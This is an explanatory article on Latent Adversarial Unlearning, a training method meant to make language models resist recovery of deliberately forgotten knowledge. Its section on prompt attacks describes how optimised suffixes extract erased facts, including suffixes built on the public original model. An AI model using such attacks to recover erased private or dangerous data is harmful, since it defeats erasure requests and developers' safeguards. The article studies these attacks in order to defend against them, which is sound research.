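# Latent Adversarial Unlearning: training language models to resist recovery of forgotten knowledge

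## What is unlearning, and how easily does the forgotten knowledge come back?

Latent Adversarial Unlearning (LAU) is a method for training large language models to forget chosen knowledge so that it is hard to recover. Yuan, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed it in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024). The final version appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. The group first built an automated test that attacks a model to draw out supposedly forgotten facts. Ordinary unlearning held up poorly against it, so they designed LAU in response.

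Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, some of which contains phone numbers, whole copyrighted novels or material that could help someone build a weapon. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the erasure of their data. Developers can't delete information from a model the way they would delete a row from a database, because training spreads it over billions of numerical weights. They could retrain the model from scratch without the offending text, but that is too expensive to do for almost any request.

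Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model trained to forget the novelist J.K. Rowling. The model no longer answers correctly when asked who wrote *Harry Potter*, but it still names Rowling when asked who created the magical world that includes Diagon Alley. Unlearning can also remove too much. The model should still be able to name Harry Potter's best friends, since that is a fact about the story and not about its author.

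### The objective and its losses

Most unlearning methods that retrain the model share one recipe. It needs a forget set $D_f$, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set $D_r$, data on which behaviour should stay the same. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise a sum of two losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\, \ell_f(y \mid x;\theta) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\, \ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)$$

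Here $x$ is a question or an opening stretch of text, and $y$ is the answer or continuation. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Yuan and colleagues weight the two equally. Without the retain term, the model could easily forget Rowling by losing its ability to write English.

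The oldest choice of forget loss is gradient ascent (GA). Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. GA runs this backwards on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y$ after $x$. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. Even when the forgotten answer has become vanishingly unlikely, GA still gains by making it more unlikely, and the push on the weights does not weaken. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, gave the outcome the name catastrophic collapse. In their experiments the model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Even the forgetting, which they judged by resemblance to a model retrained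 without the data, improved for a short while and then got worse.

Their remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO). It adapts a technique for training models on human preferences, in which every example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget set as a stock of rejected ones. In its original form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

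with $\pi_{ref}$ the original model, before unlearning, and $\beta$ a positive constant. The ratio starts at 1, because the model in training begins as a copy of the original. As the ratio shrinks, the loss levels off towards zero, so there is a floor. The gradient of NPO is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

which is 1 at the outset and fades as the answer becomes unlikely. It fades gently. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical setting, an answer that has become ten billion times less probable than it was still receives about 18% of the initial push. Smaller values of $\beta$ bring NPO closer to GA, and in the limit the two gradients coincide. For a simple logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that GA drifts away from its starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, NPO only with the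 logarithm of that number. (Yuan and colleagues print NPO with a ratio of prediction losses where the original has a ratio of probabilities. That is a different function, and the formula above is the original one.)

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of unlearning method. Some, including NPO, push a model away from its earlier predictions, some scramble its internal representation of the forget set, and some train it to refuse.

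The retain term usually takes one of two forms. Gradient descent on the retain set (GDR) is ordinary training on the data the model should retain. KLR uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the model when its predictions on retain-set text move away from those of the original model. GDR therefore pulls the model towards the correct text, while KLR pulls it towards its own former behaviour, including its mistakes. The abbreviation is added to the name of the method, so NPO with a KLR retain term is called NPO-KLR.

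### Two benchmarks and a score

Most of the evidence on LAU comes from RWKU, the Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people, including Stephen King, as targets for forgetting. All six people who developed LAU also worked on RWKU. The benchmark provides only the target's name, with no forget set, on the grounds that nobody could find every training text from which a model learned about King. Experimenters instead have the original model write down what it knows about him and train on that text. For the retain set, Yuan and colleagues used texts about unrelated targets.

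RWKU then tests the model with 13,131 questions about the targets: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial questions. The adversarial questions wrap the query in a role-play, ask it in another language, add a leading hint or use one of six other devices. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Meta's Llama 3 8B could answer before any unlearning. Another 11,379 questions, called the neighbour set, cover facts close to the target that the model should retain. For example, a model that has unlearned King should fail to answer who wrote *The Shining* but still correctly answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

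How much a model seems to have forgotten can depend on the question format. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to reply that it did not know the answer, its score on plain questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. Evidently most of the knowledge was still in the weights, and the model had learned to decline plain questions.

The second benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model can unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books; Yuan and colleagues use the news articles. The LAU experiments cover four of its six criteria: whether the model still reproduces the articles word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, whether an outsider can detect that it was trained on them, and whether it keeps its knowledge of the articles in the retain set. Results on the news articles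 also depend heavily on the retain loss. Without a retain loss, GA and NPO each lowered the score for retained knowledge from about 55 to 0. With KLR, both kept about 45 points but forgot much less, with the score on questions about the forget set falling only from 63.9 to about 50.

These are scores on ROUGE-L, a measure that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for automatic summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference answer share, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. The recall version, which RWKU uses, divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference and multiplies by 100. If the reference is "Durham, Maine", the answer "Durham, Maine" scores 100, "Stratford, Connecticut" scores 0, and "Portland, Maine" scores 50 even though it is wrong.

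So a middling average score can mean several things, and a score above zero doesn't prove that the model remembers. Lee and colleagues could check this because they had a model that had never trained on the forget set. It still scored 33.1 on questions about those news articles, using a version of ROUGE that also penalizes superfluous words. RWKU has no such model for comparison, so nobody knows what a model that knew nothing about Stephen King would score.

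The measure is still in common use. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), for example, scores forgetting by the share of reference words that the model reproduces. But *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples of factually wrong answers that score high because they copy the sentence pattern of the reference. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) compared the measure with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement. It also found that replacing ROUGE-L with a language model as judge changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU itself.

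### Attacks through the prompt

Forgotten knowledge can come back in two ways. In a relearning attack, someone who has the unlearned model's weights fine-tunes it on a little data; *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that a small part of the forget set can be enough. The second way is to word a prompt so that the model reveals the knowledge, which requires no change to the weights and is open to anyone who can query the model. A defence against one kind of attack does not necessarily help against the other. Yuan and colleagues' Dynamic Unlearning Attack (DUA) is of the second kind, and the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists it among adversarial prompting techniques.

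DUA adds a suffix to the question, a short run of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and has a computer optimise that suffix so that the forgotten answer becomes as likely as possible. For a question $x$, a suffix $q$ and a forgotten answer $y$ of $H$ tokens, the objective is

$$\min_{q}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\,(y_i \mid x,\, q,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term measures how low a probability the model assigns to the next token of the correct answer, given the question, the suffix and the answer's earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues optimise a single suffix over many questions at once, hoping it will also work on other questions.

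The objective contains the correct answer $y$, so an attacker must already know the answers to the questions used to optimise a suffix. How much an attacker could learn from DUA therefore depends on how well the suffix transfers to other questions, and the test has three settings that make this progressively harder. In the within-query setting, the attacker optimises the suffix on the test questions themselves. In the cross-query setting, the attacker has only other questions about the same person, written by GPT-4. In the cross-target setting, the attacker doesn't know whom the model has forgotten and has only questions about other people, drawn from five other unlearned models.

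The settings also differ in which model the probabilities $p$ come from. An attacker who has the unlearned model can optimise the suffix against it directly. Otherwise, the attacker can optimise the suffix on the original model and then try it on the unlearned one. The second case is more realistic when a company unlearns something from an openly available model and lets the public use the result only through a chat window.

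### The test on ten models

Yuan and colleagues used NPO to make ten unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to forget a different person, and averaged the results. As a baseline, they had GPT-4 rewrite the test questions to resemble ordinary manual attacks, with some conversational lead-in. In one rewritten question, the user claims to be writing a biography of King and to need a few details.

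The optimised suffixes worked better than these rewritten questions in all three settings. When the attacker had both the test questions and access to the unlearned model, the suffixes raised the ROUGE-L recall score by up to 15.25 points over no attack. They were less effective when the attacker lacked the test questions or did not know the target's identity.

The attacker's knowledge of the questions thus made a clear difference, but access to the unlearned model made very little. Suffixes built on the original model worked almost as well as those built on the unlearned one, and slightly better in the cross-query setting. This is plausibly because the unlearned model is a lightly altered copy of the original, so a suffix that steers one towards an answer tends to steer the other. Keeping the unlearned model's weights secret therefore achieves little while the original is free to download.

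The 15.25 points call for more caution because they come from the setting in which the attacker already had the answers. They measure how much knowledge the model still holds, not how much an attacker without the answers could extract. The cross-query and cross-target results are a better guide to that, and they showed smaller gains. The comparison also lacks a control, since all of its curves describe unlearned models. A suffix optimised to produce correct answers might well have raised the original Llama 3's score too, so some of the gain could be a general improvement in answering questions rather than recovery of forgotten knowledge.

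### What "55.2% of the questions" means

Yuan and colleagues state the result more strikingly in their abstract, saying that an attacker can recover the unlearned knowledge in "55.2% of the questions", even without the unlearned model's parameters. Their introduction gives 54% for what seems to be the same finding. Most readers will take either figure to mean that more than half of the forgotten facts came back.

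The experiment does not appear to show that, because 55.2 is very likely the average ROUGE-L recall score that the models reached under attack, and they already scored about 40 before the attack. Yuan and colleagues plot the score on an axis that runs from 40 to 58. In their main results, NPO models score between 39.0 and 43.9 on plain questions with no suffix, depending on the retain loss. The largest gain is 15.25, which added to a starting score of 40 gives 55.25, almost exactly the figure in the abstract.

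Treating the score as the share of questions answered correctly is generous, but roughly accurate when the reference answers are a word or two long. By that measure, the models answered about 55 questions in 100 correctly with the suffix and about 40 without it, a net recovery of about 15. Before unlearning, Llama 3 scored 70.3 on the plain questions. NPO lowered that score by roughly 30 points, and the best attack restored about half of them. That is still a serious failure for a method meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen the data, but the abstract makes a different claim.

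The starting score of 40 also shows that the models under attack had only partly forgotten their targets. Jin and colleagues applied NPO to the same Llama model for 100 RWKU targets and got the score on plain questions down to 21.0 when they retrained all the weights. The two experiments differ in their targets and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that NPO can remove a good deal more knowledge than it did from the ten models that DUA attacked. The test doesn't show how far a suffix would raise the score of a more thoroughly unlearned model.

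## How does Latent Adversarial Unlearning work?

An obvious defence against DUA is adversarial training, which means finding the suffixes that bring forgotten answers back and training the model to withhold the answers anyway. Yuan and colleagues saw two obstacles to doing this with prompts. There are far too many possible attack prompts to cover. Prompts are also slow to optimise, because a computer can't adjust a word slightly and must instead swap one token for another and check whether the result improves. The DUA experiments ran for up to 100 rounds of such swaps, and adversarial training would need fresh attacks throughout, since the model keeps changing.

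Latent Adversarial Unlearning starts from the premise that any adversarial prompt, whatever its wording, has to change the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between question and answer. Instead of searching for prompts, the method disturbs the activations directly and trains the model to withstand the disturbance. Activations vary continuously, so gradient descent can find a harmful disturbance in a few steps. The idea comes from earlier work on latent adversarial training, which trains models under such disturbances for many purposes besides unlearning.

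Every prompt shifts the activations, but many shifts can't be produced by any prompt. In models like Llama, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a suffix to a question changes only the activations after the question. LAU disturbs the activations of the question itself. However, a suffix may shift the later activations further than LAU allows in training. Resistance to LAU's disturbances therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to suffixes, and only attacks with real prompts can show how well the training protects against them.

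### The min-max problem

Llama 3 8B passes text through a stack of 32 layers. Each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers, and every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. LAU adds a further vector $\delta$, the latent perturbation, to the residual stream at one chosen layer. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$ be the probability that the disturbed model gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. The training problem is then

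$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\; \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa} \; -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) \right]$$

The expression after the inner "min" is the ordinary prediction loss. The inner minimisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation that most reduces this loss and so makes the forgotten answer as likely as possible. The outer maximisation is the defence, which changes the weights to keep the loss high even under that perturbation.

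The constant $\kappa$ limits the length of the perturbation. Without a limit, the attack could overwhelm the residual stream and force almost any output, including answers the model never knew. Training against such an attack would teach the model to ignore answers supplied by the attack, rather than to forget answers the model already holds. The choice of $\kappa$ therefore matters, but Yuan and colleagues do not report the value they used.

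Results from a later method show why the limit matters. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to unlearn under latent perturbations, then examined the perturbations their attack found. These pointed in much the same direction as vectors for names from the forget set, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), and were nearly unrelated to those for names from the retain set. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack recreates the forgotten concept inside the model, but the same measurement would fit an attack that partly supplies the answer instead of uncovering it.

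The same two-level structure can defend against other threats. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), for instance, perturbs the weights instead of the activations, to imitate someone fine-tuning the model.

### One training step

Yuan and colleagues place the perturbation at layer 4 and optimise it for six steps. For a model that is supposed to forget J.K. Rowling, one training step goes as follows:

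1. Take a batch of forget-set text, such as a sentence naming Rowling as the author of *Harry Potter*, and run it through the model up to layer 4.
2. Add a small random vector to the residual stream there, run the remaining layers, and measure how likely the model finds the correct text.
3. Adjust the vector so that the correct text becomes more likely, keeping its length within $\kappa$. Do this six times, leaving the weights alone.
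4. Hold the vector fixed and compute the forget loss with it in place. Add the retain loss, at equal weight, and update the model's weights to lower the sum.

The next batch gets its own perturbation, optimised against the updated model. The retain loss and the finished model use no perturbation, so the finished model runs like any other Llama. Training takes more computation, because each of the six adjustments needs another forward and backward pass through the layers above the fourth. Li and colleagues list the same overhead as a limitation of their own method.

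It is unclear whether each training example gets its own perturbation or a whole batch shares one. The formula in the paper gives each example its own, but the description refers to optimising "the perturbation vector" for each batch. A shared vector would be a weaker attack, more like DUA's single suffix for many questions.

### AdvGA and AdvNPO

The min-max problem is already a version of gradient ascent. Maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative, so flipping the sign gives

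$$\mathcal{L}_{AdvGA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa} \; \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) \right]$$

This is the GA loss, except that it uses the probability of the forgotten answer under attack instead of its ordinary probability. If $\kappa$ is zero, the two losses are the same. AdvGA also shares GA's main defect, which is that the loss has no lower bound.

The same replacement in NPO gives

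$$\mathcal{L}_{AdvNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \kappa} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The original model in the denominator runs without the perturbation. Ordinary NPO's updates shrink once an answer has become unlikely, whereas AdvNPO's shrink only once the answer is unlikely even under the best perturbation the attack can find. Each loss can be used alone or with either of the two retain terms, GDR and KLR. Including plain GA and NPO, this gives the twelve methods that Yuan and colleagues compare. They expect the approach to work with nearly any unlearning method based on gradient ascent.

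### Slips in the printed formulas

The formulas above are corrected versions. The paper contains several slips, and they survive in the text that Yuan and colleagues published at AAAI.

The paper's description of the method contains two minor slips. The first is that it calls the loss in the min-max problem a "negative cross-entropy". Cross-entropy is the ordinary prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta$, so its negative is $\log \pi_\theta$. With that loss, the inner minimisation would make the forgotten answer less likely and the outer maximisation would make it more likely, which would train the model to remember. The problem only makes sense with ordinary cross-entropy. The second slip is that the paper derives AdvGA by substituting Equation 3, which is NPO, when the intended equation is evidently Equation 2, which is GA.

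A more serious problem is that the paper's version of NPO uses a ratio of losses where the original uses a ratio of probabilities. The printed formula also has a minus sign in front of the whole expression. Minimising this function would still make the forgotten answer less likely, so it is a usable unlearning loss, but its gradient behaves differently from NPO's. AdvNPO inherits the ratio. Restoring the original form requires replacing the losses with probabilities, dropping the minus sign and turning the inner minimum into a maximum. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the code will be made public, which would show what the experiments ran.

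### Why a perturbation might help NPO

The fading weight $W$ that Zhang and colleagues derived for NPO is one possible reason the method might gain from a perturbation. The weight protects the model from collapse, but it also makes NPO stop training on an answer that only looks forgotten. If a perturbation makes the answer likely again, the weight rises and NPO resumes training on that answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.8, unlearning lowers this to 0.05, and a perturbation raises it back to 0.40. With $\beta = 1$, the weight without the perturbation is $2 \times 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8)$, or about 0.12. With the perturbation it is $2 \times 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.8)$, or about 0.67, which makes the push on the answer more than five times as strong. At $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical setting, the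 weight only rises from 0.86 to 0.97, because NPO had barely reduced it before the perturbation.

The explanation is still plausible for ordinary settings because the RWKU experiments train on passages of text rather than single answers. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can change by enormous factors. If unlearning has made a passage $10^{20}$ times less probable and a perturbation reduces this factor to $10^5$, the weight rises from 0.02 to 0.48 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

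| Example | $\beta$ | Weight without perturbation | Weight with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 0.05 lifted to 0.40 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Short answer, 0.05 lifted to 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Passage, $10^{-20}$ of its original probability lifted to $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

So the effect depends on both $\beta$ and the length of the text, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a value for $\beta$. It also depends on which formula they used. In the printed version, which uses a ratio of losses, the corresponding weight for the short answer would roughly triple at either value of $\beta$.

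The weight can't be the whole explanation, because for GA it is always 1. If a perturbation improves GA, the improvement must come from the other part of the gradient, which also changes because it is calculated at the perturbed activations. The update may then reach routes to the answer that the model doesn't use for the unperturbed question, which is the method's aim, but the paper contains no measurement that separates the two effects.

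### Which layer, and how many steps?

Yuan and colleagues tested perturbations at different layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from layer 0 to layer 30. Perturbations did not work at all at layer 0, the embedding layer, which holds the tokens' vectors before any processing. They worked best in the early layers after it, and as they moved deeper, the results came to match those of plain NPO.

Perturbing the deep layers is less effective because little computation remains for the perturbation to influence. It is harder to explain why perturbing the embedding layer is also less effective. Yuan and colleagues argue that a perturbation there alters the entire prompt, whereas a real attack only adds a suffix. But a perturbation at layer 4 also alters the activations of the entire question, and it works well. Li and colleagues instead propose that the first layers mostly process individual words, so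 perturbing them barely changes the meaning.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B-chat, which also has 32 layers, and found the same broad pattern, with layers 0 to 2 and 20 to 30 doing poorly. Their best layer was the tenth, so layer 4 is evidently not the right choice everywhere. The two results don't conflict, because Li and colleagues used a different model, benchmark and way of limiting the perturbation. Yuan and colleagues also tested layers on only one unlearned model, so the small differences they found between neighbouring layers are unreliable. The poor results at both ends of the stack are more credible, since both groups found them.

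Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps from zero to eight. The score on the forget set first fell and then rose, so too many steps made the model forget less, but every setting still gave a lower score than plain NPO. These are ordinary RWKU scores, which measure forgetting but not resistance to DUA.

The paper doesn't explain why a stronger attack in training didn't produce a stronger defence. One possible reason is instability. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is already volatile in its early phase and that attacking the model then makes matters worse. Their method starts with ordinary unlearning and later applies the perturbation only when the gradient is small, a sign that training has settled. On a benchmark of invented authors, their index of remaining knowledge, where lower is better, was 0.01 with this safeguard, 0.60 with perturbations but no safeguard,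 and 0.94 with no perturbations. LAU, as described, has no such safeguard and attacks from the first batch. That could explain why extra steps hurt it, although nobody has tested this on LAU.

### What random noise can do

The most surprising result is at zero steps, where the perturbation is just a small, unoptimised random vector. The model still forgot more than with plain NPO. Yuan and colleagues read this as a sign that even random perturbations make unlearning more robust. Some of LAU's benefit may therefore not depend on the attack.

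The fading weight doesn't explain this result, because random noise is unlikely to bring an answer back. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, worked out what small random noise $v$ does to the prediction loss $\ell$ when it is added to a model's activations $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\ell(z + v)\right] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\, \mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 \ell(z)\right)$$

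Here $\mu$ is the variance of the noise, and the trace term measures how sharply the loss curves around $z$. If the loss curves upwards, as they assume, noise raises it on average and makes the answer slightly less likely, whereas an optimised perturbation lowers the loss and makes the answer more likely. My guess is that noise helps because the weight update then has to suppress the answer across a small region of activations instead of at a single point, and other wordings of the question may fall into that region. As a control, training with random vectors of the same length as the optimised ones would show how much the optimisation itself contributes.

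Dang and colleagues also built a training method on random noise, but for a different problem. They found that unlearned models often fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. To test this, they took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, and replaced one of the wrong options with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in their forget set on dangerous biology. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 59.8% of these altered questions correctly. After unlearning with NPO-KLR, it answered 29.4% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It still scored 55.8% on the unaltered questions, so the model had learned to treat the forget-set term as a trigger for bad answers.

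Random Noise Augmentation adds noise to the original model's activations on retain-set text and uses the resulting outputs as the targets for the retain loss. This makes the unlearned model less sensitive to stray forget-set words. Accuracy on the altered questions rose from 29.4% to 48.0%, while accuracy on the unaltered ones stayed almost the same, at 55.5%.

LAU applies its noise to the forget set, while Random Noise Augmentation perturbs retain-set activations, and the two methods protect against different failures. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* likewise treats worse answers to harmless questions as a separate problem from the recovery of forgotten knowledge. Random Noise Augmentation does not remove the forgotten knowledge, and when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a little forget-set data, the ones trained with noise appeared to relearn the knowledge faster than the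 others. LAU does not perturb retain-set activations, so nothing in its objective stops a stray mention of Rowling from spoiling the answer to an unrelated question.

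## How much did it improve forgetting, and at what cost?

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiment on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They picked ten famous people from RWKU and trained a separate copy of each model to forget each person, for one epoch (a single pass through the training text). They did this with all twelve methods, the six ordinary ones and their LAU versions.

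In the table, each arrow goes from the ordinary method's score to the LAU version's, both averaged over the ten people. The forget-set score, which should be low, averages results on the fill-in-the-blank, plain and adversarial questions. The neighbour-set score should be high.

| Method | Llama 3, forget set | Llama 3, neighbour set | Llama 3.1, forget set | Llama 3.1, neighbour set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
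| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| GA → AdvGA | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 |
| with GDR | 68.8 → 62.6 | 81.4 → 79.7 | 56.3 → 42.0 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
| with KLR | 66.1 → 54.0 | 75.5 → 69.9 | 59.7 → 49.2 | 64.6 → 59.8 |
| NPO → AdvNPO | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 |
| with GDR | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 | 40.5 → 20.2 | 70.3 → 61.1 |
| with KLR | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 | 41.4 → 20.7 | 71.6 → 63.0 |

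The LAU version scored lower on the forget set in all twelve comparisons. It also scored lower on the neighbour set in eleven of them, so the extra forgetting nearly always came with a loss of related knowledge that the model was meant to keep.

Yuan and colleagues highlight NPO-KLR on Llama 3, where they report a 57% improvement in forgetting for a 10.6% loss of neighbouring knowledge. Both percentages are relative to ordinary NPO's scores. The forget-set score fell 25.9 points from 45.4, and the neighbour-set score fell 8.2 points from 77.6. The gain is more than five times the loss in percentages but only about three times the loss in points, because the forget-set score started lower. The 10.6% also leaves out the damage that ordinary NPO had already done. The finished model scored 18.2 points lower on the neighbour set than the original Llama 3, a drop of about a fifth.

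### The headline percentages

According to the paper's abstract, AdvGA and AdvNPO improve forgetting by "over 53.5%" and reduce neighbouring knowledge by less than 11.6% (11.3% in the paper's list of contributions). Only two of the twelve comparisons, AdvNPO with GDR and AdvNPO with KLR on Llama 3, show both a gain that large and a loss that small. On Llama 3.1, AdvNPO's gains were 50.0% to 51.2% and its neighbour losses were 12.0% to 13.1%.

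The headline figures are probably averages over the AdvNPO results. The six AdvNPO gains average 53.9%, which is consistent with the claimed improvement, but the six neighbour losses average 11.9%, a small error because this is slightly above the limit stated in the abstract. The larger problem is that the abstract reports the same improvement for AdvGA, whose gains ranged from 9.0% to 42.4%. AdvNPO's gains ranged from 50.0% to 61.5%, with losses of 6 to 12 points on the neighbour set.

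### AdvGA's poor results

AdvGA's largest gain, 42.4%, came from a badly damaged model. Without a retain loss, AdvGA's neighbour score on Llama 3.1 was 41.3% lower than GA's. Compared with the original model, the AdvGA model lost 36.0 points of knowledge about the target and 47.7 points about the target's neighbours. Its score for factuality, which RWKU measures with general trivia questions, was 28.8, compared with 48.7 for GA and 61.2 for the original model.

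This result contradicts the abstract's claim that the methods have "almost no impact" on general capabilities. The claim is largely accurate for AdvNPO, whose factuality score never fell more than 1.3 points below the original model's. Its reasoning and truthfulness scores stayed within 2.5 points of the original's. Each test has only 50 to 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. Yuan and colleagues leave out MMLU, which RWKU also includes.

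GDR prevented the worst of AdvGA's damage. With it, AdvGA on Llama 3.1 still scored 57.6 on the neighbour set, slightly more than GA with the same retain loss. But on Llama 3, all three versions of AdvGA removed less of the target knowledge than any version of ordinary NPO. Replacing GA with NPO lowered the forget-set score there by 28.1 points, compared with 11.2 for adding the perturbation to GA. A developer who uses GA would therefore do better to switch to NPO before adding the perturbation.

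The adversarial questions are especially relevant because LAU is meant to protect against unusual wordings. On Llama 3, AdvNPO-KLR did well on them, scoring 16.0 compared with 43.2 for NPO-KLR, but all three versions of AdvGA improved less on them than on plain questions. Without a retain loss, for example, AdvGA's plain score fell by 16.4 points and its adversarial score by only 8.0. On Llama 3.1, AdvGA's adversarial scores fell slightly more than its plain ones.

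### An unexplained result on membership inference

RWKU also tests unlearning with membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a model trained on a given text. The simplest method uses the prediction loss, since models tend to predict text from their training data unusually well. Jin and colleagues measure this loss on passages about the target and on unrelated passages. After successful unlearning, the loss should be much higher on the passages about the target. Yuan and colleagues contradict themselves about this measure. They write in the main text that a high score means the model retains the knowledge, but in the appendix they expect a higher loss on the forget set, which is consistent with RWKU.

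On Llama 3.1, the loss on passages about the target, Stephen King, was 223.5 for the original model, 234.4 after NPO-KLR and 88.9 after AdvNPO-KLR. Taken literally, training the model to forget King with AdvNPO-KLR made it far better at predicting text about him. The loss on unrelated passages fell too, from 218.8 with NPO-KLR to 74.9 with AdvNPO-KLR. All six LAU versions show such a drop on Llama 3.1, and none of the ordinary methods does. On Llama 3, by contrast, AdvNPO-KLR raised both losses.

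Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the drop. One epoch of unlearning is very unlikely to make a model more than twice as good at predicting unrelated text, so an inconsistency in the measurement seems more likely than a real effect. Membership inference depends on the gap between the two losses, which hardly changed on Llama 3.1 (15.6 with NPO-KLR and 14.0 with AdvNPO-KLR). So even if the drop is an error that affects both losses equally, there is no sign that LAU hid the training data any better on that model. On Llama 3, the gap widened from 16.1 to 29.1.

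### Smaller gains on news articles

On MUSE, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget BBC news articles. They trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best trade-off between forgetting and retained knowledge. Lee and colleagues provide two comparisons, a model that never trained on the articles and their own run of NPO-KLR.

| Model | Word-for-word copying | Questions on forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Questions on retained articles |
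|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO-KLR, run by Lee and colleagues | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| NPO-KLR, run by Yuan and colleagues | 30.1 | 54.8 | −97.7 | 48.9 |
| AdvNPO-KLR | 25.5 | 43.1 | −82.2 | 43.4 |

AdvNPO-KLR scored 11.7 points (21.4%) lower than NPO-KLR on the forgotten articles and 5.5 points lower on the retained ones. The relative improvement in forgetting was less than half what the same method achieved on RWKU. Compared with Lee and colleagues' run of NPO-KLR, which had forgotten more, AdvNPO-KLR scored 5.9 points lower on the forgotten articles and 2.0 points lower on the retained ones. Its score on the forgotten articles was still 10 points above that of the model that had never seen them. The best trade-off came from adding the perturbation to NPO with GDR, which lowered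 the score on forgotten articles from 52.1 to 45.6 and the score on retained ones by only half a point.

The GA results on MUSE are harder to interpret. The original model scored 58.4 for word-for-word copying, but Yuan and colleagues' GA model scored 73.5, so gradient ascent apparently made the copying worse. In Lee and colleagues' run, the same method reduced the score to zero. AdvGA scored 22.8, which the paper reports as a 69% improvement, but much of that improvement comes from the unusually bad baseline.

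The privacy score compares the unlearned model with the one that never saw the articles:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

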